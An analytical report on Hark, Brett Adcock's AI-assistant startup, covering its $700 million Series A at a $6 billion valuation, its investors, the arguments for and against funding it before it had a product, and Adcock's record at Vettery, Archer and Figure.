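# Hark's $700 million Series A at a $6 billion valuation

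## Hark and the May 2026 funding round

Hark is an artificial intelligence company in San Jose, California, that is building a personal AI assistant, the models behind it, and devices for using it. Brett Adcock, who also runs the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI, founded the company in 2025 and paid for its first months with $100 million of his own money. Hark had not yet released a product when it announced on 21 May 2026 that it had raised over $700 million at a valuation of $6 billion.

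Since then Hark has released software but no hardware. On 5 August it previewed Handoff, a computer-use agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by clicking and typing in a browser or on a computer, as a person would). On 6 October it launched an assistant, Hark Pro, though Wong (2026) reported in *This Startup Led by an Ex-Apple Designer Thinks a GUI for AI* that the company was not ready to share anything about its devices.

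### The investors

The May deal was a Series A, which is usually a company's first large sale of shares to professional investors. Parkway Venture Capital led the round, which normally means negotiating the price and main terms on which the other investors buy. Hark named eleven other investors: the chipmaker Nvidia; AMD Ventures, Intel Capital and Qualcomm Ventures, the venture arms of three other chip companies; Salesforce Ventures, the venture arm of the business-software company; the asset managers Brookfield and ARK Invest; and the venture firms Align Ventures, Greycroft, Prime Movers Lab and Tamarack Global. Hark described the round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than it accepted, but did not say how much more.

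No one said how much each investor contributed. Three law firms announced their part in the deal. DLA Piper (2026) advised Parkway, and Latham & Watkins (2026) acted for AMD. *Align Ventures Invests in Hark's $700 Million Series A* (2026) names Align as Cooley's client. These notices leave little doubt that the round took place roughly as Hark described it, but none gives the client's share. Intel Capital reposted Hark's release without adding a figure or a comment. Nvidia, for example, could have invested $2 million or $200 million, so the list of investors shows which companies wanted a stake but not how strongly.

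The four chip companies and Salesforce are strategic investors, meaning they invest partly because doing so may help their own business, for example by winning a customer. Hark was an Nvidia customer before the round, since it trains its models on Nvidia chips.

At least four of Hark's twelve named investors, including the lead, already had money in Figure, Adcock's robot company. Parkway led Figure's September 2025 round, which valued the company at $39 billion, and Sacra's company profile *Figure AI* lists Brookfield, Nvidia and Intel Capital among the other participants. These investors had presumably seen more of how Adcock works than a newcomer could, and they also had an existing interest in his success.

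### What $700 million bought

The $6 billion is a post-money valuation: the price of one new share multiplied by all the company's shares, counting the ones just sold. It therefore includes the cash that the investors put in. Take the $700 million away and Hark was worth $5.3 billion on paper the moment before the money arrived. The investors' stake follows from the same two numbers. $700 million divided by $6 billion is 0.117, so they bought about 11.7% of the company. (Hark said "over" $700 million, which leaves a little room: $720 million would have bought 12%.)

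Both results assume that the whole sum went into new shares at a single price. In some rounds, founders or early employees also sell some of their own shares, and the company receives none of that money. Hark did not say whether this happened and published no share terms, but Forge's *Hark stock*, a listing on a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives several of them. Forge bases its valuations on the certificates of incorporation that companies submit, and for Hark's Series A it lists 18,490,978 shares at $37.86 each. That comes to $700.1 million, so new shares account for the entire $700 million. At $37.86 a share, a $6 billion company has about 158.5 million shares, of which the new ones make up 11.7%.

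Forge's listing describes Hark as a provider of secure data exchange for enterprises, which sounds like a different company, but its figures for the round agree with one another and with Hark's announcement. The listing also names Hark's founder, Adcock, as a Series A investor, though Hark's own list omits him. If Forge is right, some of the $700 million came from Adcock.

Forge records a 1.0x non-participating liquidation preference, which matters for how to read the $6 billion valuation. This is a common protection for investors in young companies. If someone buys Hark, the Series A holders can either take back their original $700 million before ordinary shareholders receive anything, or convert to ordinary shares and receive 11.7% of the price. (Debts and any other preferred shares would complicate this.) If Hark sold for $2 billion, for example, an 11.7% share would be worth about $233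 million, so the investors would take the $700 million and leave $1.3 billion for everybody else. Converting would bring them more only if the price exceeded $6 billion. The Series A investors would lose money in a sale only if Hark sold for less than $700 million.

The ordinary shares held by founders and staff normally carry no such protection, but a post-money valuation counts every share at the price of the protected ones. So $6 billion is somewhat more than an investor would have paid for the whole company on ordinary terms. The public figures are not enough to calculate the difference.

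### From a private project to a public launch

Accounts of when Hark began differ by several months. The Next Web's *Brett Adcock's AI hardware startup Hark raises $700m at $6bn valuation* puts the founding in late 2025, and 9to5Mac's *Mystery AI lab that poached iPhone Air designer revealed* (2026), published on 9 January, says Hark started "just a few weeks ago". But TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc, a new AI lab building 'personal intelligence'* (2026) reports eight months of secret work before the company's public launch on 24 March 2026, which would put the start in about July 2025. The digest is an automated summary of a technology talk show and misspells Hark's name throughout.

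The earlier evidence suggests that the work began in July, even if the company was founded later. *Figure AI CEO Launches New $100M Embodied AI Lab* reports that Adcock was looking that month for two "hardcore recruiters for a special project" who would work with him directly. He did not name the project, so the link to Hark is a guess, though a good one. The first firm date is 29 October 2025, when the filing history in *HARK Trademark* shows that Adcock AGI Inc. applied for the name. The application covered virtual-assistant software and "computer hardware for intelligent voice-controlled devices", so devices were part of the plan from the beginning rather than added later for investors. The reports of a founding in late 2025 seem to date the company from when outsiders first heard of it.

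In December 2025, the technology news site The Information obtained a memo in which Adcock told Figure's employees and investors about the new lab. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches new AI lab Harc with $100M of personal capital* (2025) covered the story on 18 December. Adcock would put in $100 million and run Hark while staying on as chief executive of Figure. Hark's first cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models, had come online that Monday, though its size was not disclosed. Adcock wanted to build "human-centric" AI that would "think proactively, recursively improve and care deeply about people", according to the memo as quoted by 9to5Mac. Recursive improvement usually means AI that helps to build better versions of itself. Hark's later announcements omit the phrase and focus on memory, speech and personal service.

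The memo went to Figure's investors, so Parkway and the three other investors that backed both companies probably heard about Hark from Adcock himself, about three months before its official launch.

Hark's best-known recruit was Abidur Chowdhury, an industrial designer who had joined Apple in 2019 and presented the iPhone Air in Apple's launch video of September 2025. Smith (2025), in *The iPhone Air can't catch a break*, reported on 18 November that Chowdhury had left for a then-unnamed AI startup. On 6 January 2026 Bloomberg identified it as Hark, with Chowdhury as head of design. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Hark Hires Ex-Apple Designer Abidur Chowdhury*, which relays the Bloomberg story, adds that 30 engineers from companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon had also joined Hark and that it planned to release its first model in the summer. Hark later introduced Chowdhury as "the lead designer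 for the iPhone at Apple", while Smith describes him more modestly as a designer of rising prominence whom Apple had picked for a high-profile video.

Hark launched publicly on 24 March 2026. It announced that it would build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can support many products. Its models would be multimodal, handling speech, text and images together, and would keep a lasting memory of each user. Hark would also make the software, devices and interface itself. Making all these parts in one company, instead of buying some of them, is called vertical integration. A startup could instead rent a model from one of the big AI labs and sell its assistant as an app on other companies' phones, at a small fraction of the cost.

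Much of that cost lies in training, which has two broad stages. In pre-training, usually the more expensive stage, a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant or agent. A company can skip pre-training by starting from a model that somebody else has pre-trained and released. Hark said in March that it would do both stages, on a cluster of thousands of Nvidia's B200 chips due online in April. At that point Adcock's $100 million was still its only funding, according to Observer's *Flying Car Billionaire Brett Adcock Launches Startup to Build Personal A.I.* (2026). Pre-training models and manufacturing consumer devices could plausibly use up that sum quickly, and the Series A came two months later.

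The Next Web wrongly lists headcount among the things that Hark had not disclosed by the time of the round. Hark reported more than 45 researchers, engineers and designers in its March release, and Observer reported that the company expected to reach 100 in the first half of 2026. TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock launches Harc AI lab* (2026) summarises an interview from less than a week after the launch, in which Adcock spoke of more than 50, about two-thirds of them from leading AI labs. He also said that robots made by Figure, his other company, were already using Hark's voice software, so Hark's technology had at least one user before the round.

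### What Hark promised, and what it left out

Hark described its release schedule slightly more loosely in May than in March. In March, it planned to release software and models "as soon as this summer", with devices "soon after". In May, it said the models would come "later this summer", giving users early access to the assistant, and that devices would follow. It gave no date for the devices either time.

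Adcock told Bloomberg that Hark was working on "a family of AI devices both for yourself and for the home", according to PYMNTS's *Hark Raises $700 Million For AI Hardware Development*. He said they would differ from existing phones, wearables and smart glasses, but did not say what form they would take. SiliconANGLE's *Hark raises $700M+ to build 'personalized intelligence' devices* (2026) describes a demonstration video on Hark's website in which the company's models book restaurant tables, shop online and do research, with support for voice commands. These are tasks for a computer-use agent. Adcock had said in his March interview that agents that work from the pixels on a screen were only just emerging, with little precedent for how to build them well.

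Hark said it would use the money to hire people and secure computing infrastructure, and that it would train its next generation of models at its B200 data center. SiliconANGLE, drawing on a report by the news site TechCrunch, reported that Hark wanted to hire hardware engineers, AI researchers and designers. Hark didn't break down the spending between salaries, computing and device development, which would have helped show whether its priority was pre-training models or building up factories and suppliers.

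In May, Hark had not disclosed what form its devices would take, what they would cost or where they would first go on sale. It also named no customers and gave no plan for earning revenue, whether from device sales, subscriptions or a cut of the purchases its agent makes. The lack of a revenue plan is more serious for an AI assistant than for an ordinary gadget such as a speaker. A speaker's maker has paid most of its costs by the time the speaker is sold, but an assistant that runs on large models in a data center costs its maker money every time somebody uses it. SiliconANGLE pointed out that if many people took up Hark's devices, the cost of running the models in data centers could become prohibitive, and Hark might have to build smaller models that run on the devices themselves.

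## The arguments for and against funding Hark before it had a product

When Hark raised $700 million, the public could watch a demonstration video but could not try anything the company had made. The case for funding it therefore rested largely on an argument about what AI products should become. Adcock and his head of design, Chowdhury, made that argument in a memo, two press releases and several interviews, and technology journalists disputed much of it. The chipmakers may also have had reasons to invest that had little to do with Hark's chances of success.

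### The backers' case

Neither Adcock nor Chowdhury set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements add up to this:

1. Chat windows, phones and laptops are a poor way to use AI, because they date from before it.
2. A really useful assistant would remember its user, anticipate what that person needs and do the work.
3. Such an assistant works best if one company designs the models, the software and the devices together.
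4. The large AI labs are busy with coding tools, and few companies are building for ordinary people.
5. So a company that concentrates on this, with a strong team and enough money, can win.

Adcock wrote in an internal memo in January 2026, quoted in TechCrunch's *Meet the former Apple designer building a new AI interface at Hark* (2026), that current models "feel quite dumb" and that the devices people use to access them are "fundamentally pre-AI". He wanted something closer to Jarvis, the AI butler in the Iron Man films, or the AI companion in the film *Her*.

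Chowdhury, who at first thought generative AI was a fad, talked more about chores. He told TechCrunch that filling in forms, booking travel or planning a home renovation can take up whole evenings, and that people also worry about these jobs during the working day. He thought AI could take over most of them if it sat at "the base layer of everything we touched" rather than in another app or website. He said this requires knowledge of the user because designers, who have traditionally looked for the simplest thing that suits everyone, will in future look for the right thing for each individual.

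In its March release, Hark promised a memory that would learn a person's preferences, goals and aspirations, and Adcock described a system that "begins to think like you and sometimes ahead of you". By May, Hark was criticizing today's AI for having "no persistent memory of who you are". That claim is overstated, because ChatGPT has had a memory feature since 2024, but Hark clearly had something more thorough in mind.

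According to Summify, which publishes automated summaries of podcasts, Adcock said on *My First Million* in August that Hark's devices would replace phones and computers. Most apps would disappear from view, and an AI operating system might replace the app store. The main product would be a new kind of "mega device", which glasses and other wearables might supplement.

The claim about the large labs comes mainly from Chowdhury, who told TechCrunch in *Hark raises $700M Series A for its secretive ‘universal’ AI interface* (2026) that Anthropic was putting coding tools first and that OpenAI was moving the same way ahead of its stock-market listing. He granted that tools for making software were working well, but said "we haven't really seen that for the normal person yet". He thought that with its focus, its team and the new money, Hark could make "something really special".

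Adcock had made a more technical version of the same point in March. According to TBPN Digest, he thought the leading labs' models relied heavily on text and that researchers had neglected models that understand what they see and learn from interacting with the world. He also gave the need for focus as the reason Hark was not a department of Figure. Figure's models have to predict the physics of grasping, touch and movement, while Hark's are for consumer electronics. The two companies would each take half of the same data center and pay separately.

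Chowdhury told TechCrunch that a series of demos by his team had impressed Hark's investors. Journalists had not seen the demos, and he would not describe what they showed.

The investors have explained very little. Parkway's lawyers at DLA Piper called the deal a "landmark financing", which is the closest thing to a statement from Parkway's side. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, endorsed part of the argument in Hark's March release, two months before the round. He said that agents able to "understand context, reason across modalities, and act on our behalf" would define personal AI, and that building them takes enormous computing power, which Nvidia sells.

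ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund Portfolio* (2026), which lists the fund's investments at the end of September, describes "Hark Labs" as a maker of "decision intelligence infrastructure" for businesses in regulated industries. That description doesn't fit a personal assistant at all. Forge's share listing also describes Hark as an enterprise company, so ARK and Forge may both have confused it with another firm with a similar name. The ARK fund also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so ARK can do well whether or not Hark outcompetes them.

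### Should one company build everything?

Someone who agrees that phones are clumsy and that memory matters could still prefer to build an app on another company's model, which is cheaper. Hark argued in March that building the parts together is "essential". Adcock said that personal AI as a computing platform "only becomes possible when the entire stack is built together".

Hark's brief explanation was that its devices should listen, see and respond in real time throughout the day. The rest of the reasoning is easy to infer. An assistant that listens all day has to do some of its computing on the device and some in a data center, and the split affects battery life, delay and privacy. A company that makes both the device and the model can shrink the model to fit the device's chip, or choose microphones and cameras to suit the model. A phone app maker has to work with the phone's existing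 hardware and within Apple's or Google's limits on what apps can do in the background.

The Next Web, though sceptical of Hark overall, thought that integrating "models and silicon" from the first day was the version of the bet most likely to produce a defensible product, meaning one that rivals can't easily copy. (Silicon is going a bit far. Hark had announced devices, but no chips of its own.)

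The usual objection is that Hark's plan is slow. An unsigned post on the trade blog Technologies.org, *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B* (2026), compares the plan with Apple's approach and notes that integration promises a better product but slows the company down. Each part has to wait for the others. If Hark's own model falls behind, so do its devices, whereas a startup that rents its model can switch whenever a better one comes out.

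The argument for integration is also stronger for some parts than for others. Memory, for instance, doesn't obviously require a company to train its own model, because ordinary software can store facts about a user and pass the relevant ones to any model with each request. Fast, natural speech on a small device is probably a better reason to design the model and the hardware together. So Hark could be right about integration in general and still be spending money to build parts it could have bought.

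Other critics doubt that anyone needs new hardware. Curry (2026), in *Figure AI Founder Bets on ‘Family’ of AI Devices with New Venture*, pointed out that a good smartphone already has excellent cameras and plenty of processing power. Most people type to chatbots, which is far easier on a phone than on a pin or a pair of glasses, and Curry thought people also find it more natural to talk to a phone.

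Chowdhury would agree with some of this. He told TechCrunch in March that he was "not the biggest believer" in most wearable AI, and that pins with cameras made him uncomfortable, because he didn't want to put a layer between people and the world. His separate complaint about phones is that companies have designed everything around the existing platforms, so very few are trying to find out what else is possible. That is a reason to experiment, but it doesn't establish what the better device would be, and Chowdhury said Hark couldn't yet reveal how people would experience its product.

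### The sceptics' case

The journalists who doubted Hark did not write as a group, and none of them said outright that the investors had made a mistake. The strongest argument that their objections support is this:

1. Hark had released nothing that outsiders could test, and had said little about its device or who would buy it.
2. Capable, well-funded teams had already launched AI gadgets, and the gadgets failed.
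3. Much larger companies want the same market.
4. Money pays for staff, chips and time, but it cannot make people want a product.
5. So a $700 million round is not a sign that Hark has found something people will buy.

Hark's secrecy bothered almost everyone who wrote about the company. In March, Gizmodo's *Figure AI Founder and iPhone Air Designer Team Up on Mystery AI* called the product "opaque". After the round, The Next Web said the money would let Hark keep its plans secret for a while longer, and TechCrunch thought the most notable thing about the deal was how little Hark had revealed.

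Critics most often cite two earlier gadgets that failed, Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit r1, whose makers hoped to free people from their phones. Gizmodo named Meta's smart glasses as a possible exception, calling them modestly successful though controversial. The Next Web concluded that the round had not given Hark product-market fit, which means enough demand for a product to sustain a business.

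The critics' most specific worry is privacy, because an assistant can only know the details of someone's life by also taking in what friends, colleagues and strangers say and do nearby. When TechCrunch asked Chowdhury how Hark would do this without making those people uncomfortable, he smiled and said, "Sounds like that would make a great product." *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B* treats this as a social problem that engineering alone won't solve. Curry expected that a backlash against always-on devices in public and at work could send users back to their phones.

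Hark's defenders have a decent reply to critics who cite the failed gadgets. *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B* argues that Humane and Rabbit had a sensible idea, but their hardware arrived before the models were good enough, and neither company had the money or time to close the gap. On this account, money can't create demand, but it can keep a company going until its product is good enough for people to want. Releasing the software first, for devices people already own, would also let Hark find out whether anyone liked the assistant before it manufactured anything. The same post concedes that it is unclear whether people who like the software would then buy a device.

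Chowdhury responds to the concern about larger companies by pointing to Hark's focus, arguing that few companies work *solely* on interfaces and hardware for AI. OpenAI is developing a device with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, which makes it hard to maintain that the big labs care only about coding. But Chowdhury's narrower claim can be true even if every large technology company has a device in development. The sceptics would answer that Apple, Google, Meta and Samsung hardly need to work solely on AI devices, since they already make devices by the million. Hark's spokesperson declined to discuss the comparison with Ive when TechCrunch raised it.

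Backers mostly answer the complaint that nobody could test anything by pointing to the team. Hark had hired hardware engineers from Apple, Tesla and Meta, and said that each member of the team had more than ten years' experience with widely used consumer devices. Even The Next Web granted that Adcock, who founded the electric-aircraft company Archer Aviation, had "shipped hardware before, at Archer and Figure". Gizmodo was less impressed by the same history, describing Archer as a company that investors believe will eventually have revenue and Figure as one that "makes impressive demos". If that is fair, the demos Hark gave its investors should count for less, because an assistant that works under conditions its makers chose may still fail when strangers use it all day.

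### What the chipmakers' presence shows

Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm are the best-known names on Hark's list of investors, and it is tempting to treat them as expert judges of an AI company. The Next Web hinted at a reason for caution when it observed that several of the investors "sit on more than one side of the AI hardware question". The outlet left the point there. Spelled out, the argument would be:

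1. Chipmakers sell products that Hark needs, either to train and run its models or to put inside its devices.
2. A chipmaker that invests can therefore gain in two ways, from a rise in Hark's shares and from extra sales to Hark.
3. The profit on those sales could exceed whatever the chipmaker loses on the shares.
4. So a chipmaker may sensibly invest even if it doubts that Hark will succeed, and its presence says little about Hark's prospects.

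Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker invests $20 million in Hark, and Hark then buys $60 million more of the chipmaker's chips than it otherwise would have. If half of that is profit, the chipmaker makes $30 million on the chips and comes out $10 million ahead even if its Hark shares become worthless. If Hark would have bought the same chips anyway, the investment earns the chipmaker only the shares.

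A supporter of Hark can accept most of this and still welcome the chipmakers' investment. The Next Web thought having both Nvidia and AMD as shareholders would help Hark get chips, which are often the main bottleneck for companies like it. *Hark Raises $700M Series A at $6B* says the investor list looks like "a supply chain insurance policy". If so, the chipmakers' involvement improves Hark's chances, whatever their motives.

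The strategic reading is a reason to ignore one apparent sign that Hark will succeed, but not a reason to think Hark will fail. It also doesn't apply to Parkway, which has no chips to sell.

### Where the views part

A good deal of this is common ground. Both sides think that the first wave of AI gadgets was bad, and nobody disputes that $700 million buys a lot of time. The remaining disagreements come down to five questions:

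1. The founder's record: does what Adcock did at his earlier companies show that he can deliver a consumer product, or mainly that he can raise money and put on a good demo?
2. The price: even if Hark's plan is sound, how large would the company have to become, and how likely would that have to be, to justify $6 billion?
3. The chipmakers' motives: did they invest because they expected Hark to do well, or because they wanted its custom?
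4. The technology: can Hark build models good enough for the assistant it describes, and does it need to build them itself?
5. The demand: will enough people let an assistant remember their lives and act for them, and will they pay for it or buy a new device to use it?

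## What Brett Adcock's earlier companies show

Hark is at least the fifth company that Adcock has founded or co-founded. He sold the first, a recruitment site called Vettery, took the electric-aircraft company Archer Aviation public, and still runs the robot maker Figure. He also started Cover, which works on AI security to prevent school shootings, but neither The Next Web nor Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock from December, credits it with a product or a sale. Anyone judging Hark by its founder in May therefore had to rely mostly on Vettery, Archer and Figure.

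### Vettery and Archer

Adcock studied business at the University of Florida. His first success was a software company, Vettery, an online hiring marketplace he co-founded in 2013. The Adecco Group, a large staffing company, bought it in 2018. The Next Web puts the price at $100 million, though some press accounts say $110 million. Adcock's share isn't public. Vettery is still the clearest success on his record, because an outside company that knew the recruitment business bought all of it.

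Archer, which Adcock co-founded in 2018 to build electric air taxis, is harder to judge. It joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2021 at a valuation of about $2.7 billion by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then looks for a private business to merge with. SPACs were popular at the time with companies that had big plans and little or no revenue. Archer was one of these, as it didn't yet have an aircraft certified to carry passengers.

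*SRS #292 Brett Adcock*, a Shawn Ryan Show podcast episode with a promotional biography, credits Adcock with helping to design and flight-test five generations of aircraft. It also says that Archer developed its own flight software, motors and battery systems, so Adcock already preferred to build everything in-house before Hark. The biography mentions a $1.5 billion partnership with United Airlines. This was a conditional order for aircraft that Archer was still developing, so it showed interest from a serious customer but brought in little money at the time.

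Adcock left Archer in 2022, about a year after its listing, and founded Figure the same year. An admiring YesPress profile maintains that Archer wasn't failing and that he wanted a harder problem. Other people have had to certify the aircraft, manufacture it in quantity and find passengers. The Next Web was generous in crediting him with having shipped hardware at Archer, because his team had built aircraft that flew but had not delivered any to a paying airline when he left.

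Archer probably still made Adcock rich. According to Sacra, he started Figure with $100 million of his own money. Vettery can't have supplied all of that, since it sold for only about $100 million and he wasn't its only owner. Much of it probably came from his Archer shares, which he could sell or borrow against after the listing. Investors who bought Archer shares on the stock market took over the risk that air taxis would never make money.

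### What Figure has delivered

Figure is the best guide to Hark, because Adcock has run it from the start and is still there. After Adcock put in $100 million of his own money, Figure raised $70 million in May 2023 and $675 million in February 2024, the latter at a $2.6 billion valuation. Figure (2025) then announced in September 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in a further round at a $39 billion valuation. The stakes people bought in early 2024 had risen almost fifteenfold in value in about a year and a half, but investors won't have that money until they sell their shares.

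It has also hired well, with engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple, and it now has 700 to 800 staff. In February 2026 its factory was finishing one Figure 03, its current model, every three hours, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). Figure planned to reach one every 30 minutes within months.

A line that never stops would make about 2,900 robots a year at one every three hours, or about 17,500 at one every 30 minutes. In November Adcock said Figure had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus. The factory would make a thousand in three weeks at the faster rate, so unless Figure has sent most of its robots elsewhere, it can't have kept up that rate for long. Over a thousand humanoid robots is still a lot for a company founded in 2022.

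It is much less clear what Figure's robots do for customers. The company has named two, the carmaker BMW and the retail group Catalyst Brands, and Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that it has published few deployment numbers. Notebookcheck reports that Figure aims to deploy 200,000 robots by 2029, with revenue of over $9 billion. In Sourcery's interview *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, Adcock talked about eventually making a million a year. He said in November that the factory could build about 40,000 a year at full rate. Making 200,000 would take five years at that rate, so the 2029 target requires a much larger factory and many buyers.

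The best data on what the robots can do comes from Figure. In September 2026 it reported that robots running Helix 2.5, the latest version of its AI system, had completed 237 of 420 household trials (about 56%) in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that the system had not trained in. Working in an unfamiliar home is the right thing to test, and Figure deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering number. But nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations.

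Two years earlier, TIME reported Adcock's claim that an older robot, Figure 02, could perform 80% to 90% of manual human tasks. He may have meant only that the robot's body was capable of the movements. Most readers would have understood him to mean that its AI could carry out the tasks unaided, and in 2026 a newer robot with newer software still fell well short of that.

### Disputes over Adcock's claims

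In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Fortune (2025) asked BMW, a spokesperson said that only one Figure robot was working at the South Carolina plant at any given time. It was practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours. In March the work moved into live production, but it still involved one robot doing one job. The robot took metal parts from a container and put them on a fixture for another machine to weld. Adcock then wrote "This isn't a test" in a post with a video of the robot at work.

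BMW referred questions about the discrepancy to Adcock, and neither he nor Figure answered Fortune. BMW confirmed that the partnership was real but wouldn't say whether several robots were taking turns, and the video shows a second robot standing idle beside the first, so there may well have been a "fleet" of some kind. "End-to-end operations" is much harder to defend as a description of a robot practising one step after hours.

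The robot does seem to have done useful work later. YesPress says it contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles, but the profile is too promotional to be conclusive, and "contributed" could mean that the robot loaded some of the parts. If the figure is roughly right, Adcock's February description became partly true later. That would be a reason to read Hark's announcements as forecasts, even when they are in the present tense.

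A similar argument began in November 2026. On 18 November Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival robot called Optimus, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, citing a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved its table. Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second clip of a Figure 03 picking up an apple and finding it again after a person moved the table. He called this "zero shot and fully autonomous", meaning that the robot had not trained on that task and nobody was controlling it.

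If that description is accurate, the clip is a good answer to Musk's example. It doesn't show how often the robot would succeed, and the 56% from the home trials is more useful for that. That rate is also relevant to another claim from the same month, when Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, but stressed that he couldn't promise it. If a robot has a 56% chance of completing each chore, and the results are independent, it will finish five in a row about 6% of the time. To have an even chance of finishing ten in a row, it would need to succeed at about 93% of chores. This calculation is a bit harsh, because a robot that can try again after a mistake doesn't need a perfect run, but six months is a short time to improve that much.

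The most serious allegations are about safety. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The complaint, which Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes at length, makes several further allegations:

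- Figure had no formal safety procedures when Gruendel arrived, and Adcock and the chief engineer disliked written product requirements.
- In a test in July 2025, a robot struck with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gruendel warned Adcock in a Slack message that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, and got no reply.
- A malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee.
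- Executives weakened a safety plan after investors had seen it and liked it.

A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called the claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise and a note of praise the day after the July test, about two months before he lost his job. If true, this casts some doubt on the company's explanation but doesn't rule it out. As of early December 2026, no trial had tested these claims.

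Ordinary factory robots can also kill people, which is why factories put fences around them, so the strength of Figure's robot is not especially damning. It matters more whether Figure had working procedures to protect its staff, and whether it fired somebody for asking for them. Much of that should be in Slack messages and other records that a court can examine. Until a court does, the lawsuit is weak evidence about Adcock. If the allegations about ignored messages and written requirements are true, they would matter for Hark too, because a company building an assistant that remembers someone's life and acts on their behalf also has to take safety work seriously.

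### The investors who came back

The BMW dispute and the lawsuit were both public when Hark raised its money, but they didn't deter Figure's investors from backing it. Eight of Hark's twelve investors also appear in Figure's announcement of its September 2025 round: Parkway, Nvidia, Brookfield, Intel Capital, Qualcomm Ventures, Align Ventures, Tamarack Global and Salesforce (counting Salesforce and its venture arm as one). Parkway led both rounds, eight months apart. The other four on Hark's list are AMD Ventures, ARK Invest, Greycroft and Prime Movers Lab. Some of them may also own Figure shares, since the announcement covers only one round.

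The favorable interpretation is that these eight investors knew more than anyone else. Large shareholders in a private company usually see accounts and progress reports that journalists don't. They could compare Adcock's public statements with what Figure was doing, and they had some idea of how he handles money and deadlines. If Figure had been in serious trouble, they probably wouldn't have funded a second company that takes up its chief executive's time.

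On the other hand, Figure had not yet proved these investors right. In May 2026 their latest investment in it was eight months old, and any gains were on paper, at a price that Parkway had helped set. They also had a reason to buy into Hark even if they thought $6 billion was too much. An investor who owns only Figure shares loses some of Adcock's time to Hark and gains nothing if Hark succeeds. Buying Hark shares hedges against that and keeps the investor on good terms with a founder who can choose whom to let into his next round.

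None of this is improper, and the two explanations are compatible, but the hedging motive makes the price a poor measure of Hark's own merits. A lead investor with no stake in Figure would have been much better evidence. The four investors who don't appear in Figure's announcement come closer to that, but they bought into a round that Parkway led, and one is the venture arm of AMD, which may want Hark as a customer.

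### Running two companies at once

Adcock runs Hark from an office close to Figure's. The two companies plan to share a data center, and Figure's robots use Hark's voice software. Neither company has said what Figure pays for the software, if anything, or whether any staff work for both.

The price of that software matters because the companies have different owners. If Figure paid Hark too much, money would move from Figure's shareholders to Hark's. Investors with similar stakes in both would be little affected. Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, who backed Figure in 2024 and aren't among Hark's listed investors, would lose, and a Hark investor with no Figure shares would gain. If Figure paid too little, the reverse would happen. No one has accused Adcock of either, but a new investor in Hark would want to see the contract.

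His time is the more obvious problem. Figure is trying to get robots ready for people's homes by about May 2027, while Hark has a family of devices to design. Both companies also need a lot of money. In September 2026 Figure agreed to an initial $3.5 billion deal for computing power with the cloud company Nscale, nearly twice the roughly $1.9 billion that Sacra says Figure has ever raised. Unless its revenue grows very fast, Figure will have to raise more, probably from some of the same investors Hark will want to approach. Adcock's greatest strength is raising money, but both companies may need him to do it at the same time.

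Hark shares Adcock with Figure, but it benefits from his experience there. He ended Figure's partnership with OpenAI, and the company's robots now run on its own models. Moving from a partner's AI to its own is close to what Hark is attempting. Adcock has also delegated design at Hark to Chowdhury, who may not need his supervision every day.

### What the record predicts

Hark's early history closely resembles Figure's. In both cases Adcock put in $100 million, hired from famous companies and then raised around $700 million from outside investors. Reaching a round of that size took Figure about two years and Hark less than one. In May 2026 there was good reason to expect Hark to keep attracting money and talented people, and to have working prototypes to show.

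Adcock's earlier companies also gave reason to expect a usable product, perhaps a little late and less complete than the announcements implied. Hark previewed its software in August and launched it in October, which more or less matches that expectation.

Adcock's record offers very little evidence of whether ordinary people will want what Hark makes. Archer's best-known customer was an airline. Figure's best-known customers are a carmaker and a retail group, and Contrary Research reports that Figure planned to sell to businesses before households. Adcock says Figure will sell home robots only once it has proved them safe and reliable.

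Business customers can be very patient with an unfinished product. BMW gave Figure's robot a single task in a controlled part of the plant and let it practise after hours before it touched a production car. Someone who tries a personal assistant will give it all sorts of tasks on the first day, and may delete it if it gets two of them wrong. Vettery is the closest Adcock has come to serving this kind of customer, since it needed individual job-seekers to sign up. But they hoped to find work through it, and employers paid for the service.

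## Whether a $6 billion valuation can be justified

Investors usually value an established company from its sales or profits. They might pay ten times a year's revenue, or more if the company is growing fast. Hark had no revenue in May 2026, so its investors had to guess how large it could become and how likely that was.

### How investors price a company with no sales

Venture investors expect many of their companies to fail, and rely on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest. A small chance of a huge outcome can therefore justify a high price, even for a company that will probably fail. If Hark had a 10% chance of one day being worth $60 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value would be $6 billion. This calculation leaves out the years of waiting and the extra shares Hark will have to sell along the way.

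The amount of cash a company needs also affects its price. PitchBook (2026), a data company that publishes a quarterly report with the National Venture Capital Association, puts the median American Series A in the first half of 2026 at $19.4 million and the median pre-money valuation, the value before the new cash goes in, at $64 million. A company that matched both medians would be worth about $83 million after its round. Hark's $700 million round is more than eight times that value, so a founder who needs that much money has to persuade investors to accept a very unusual valuation.

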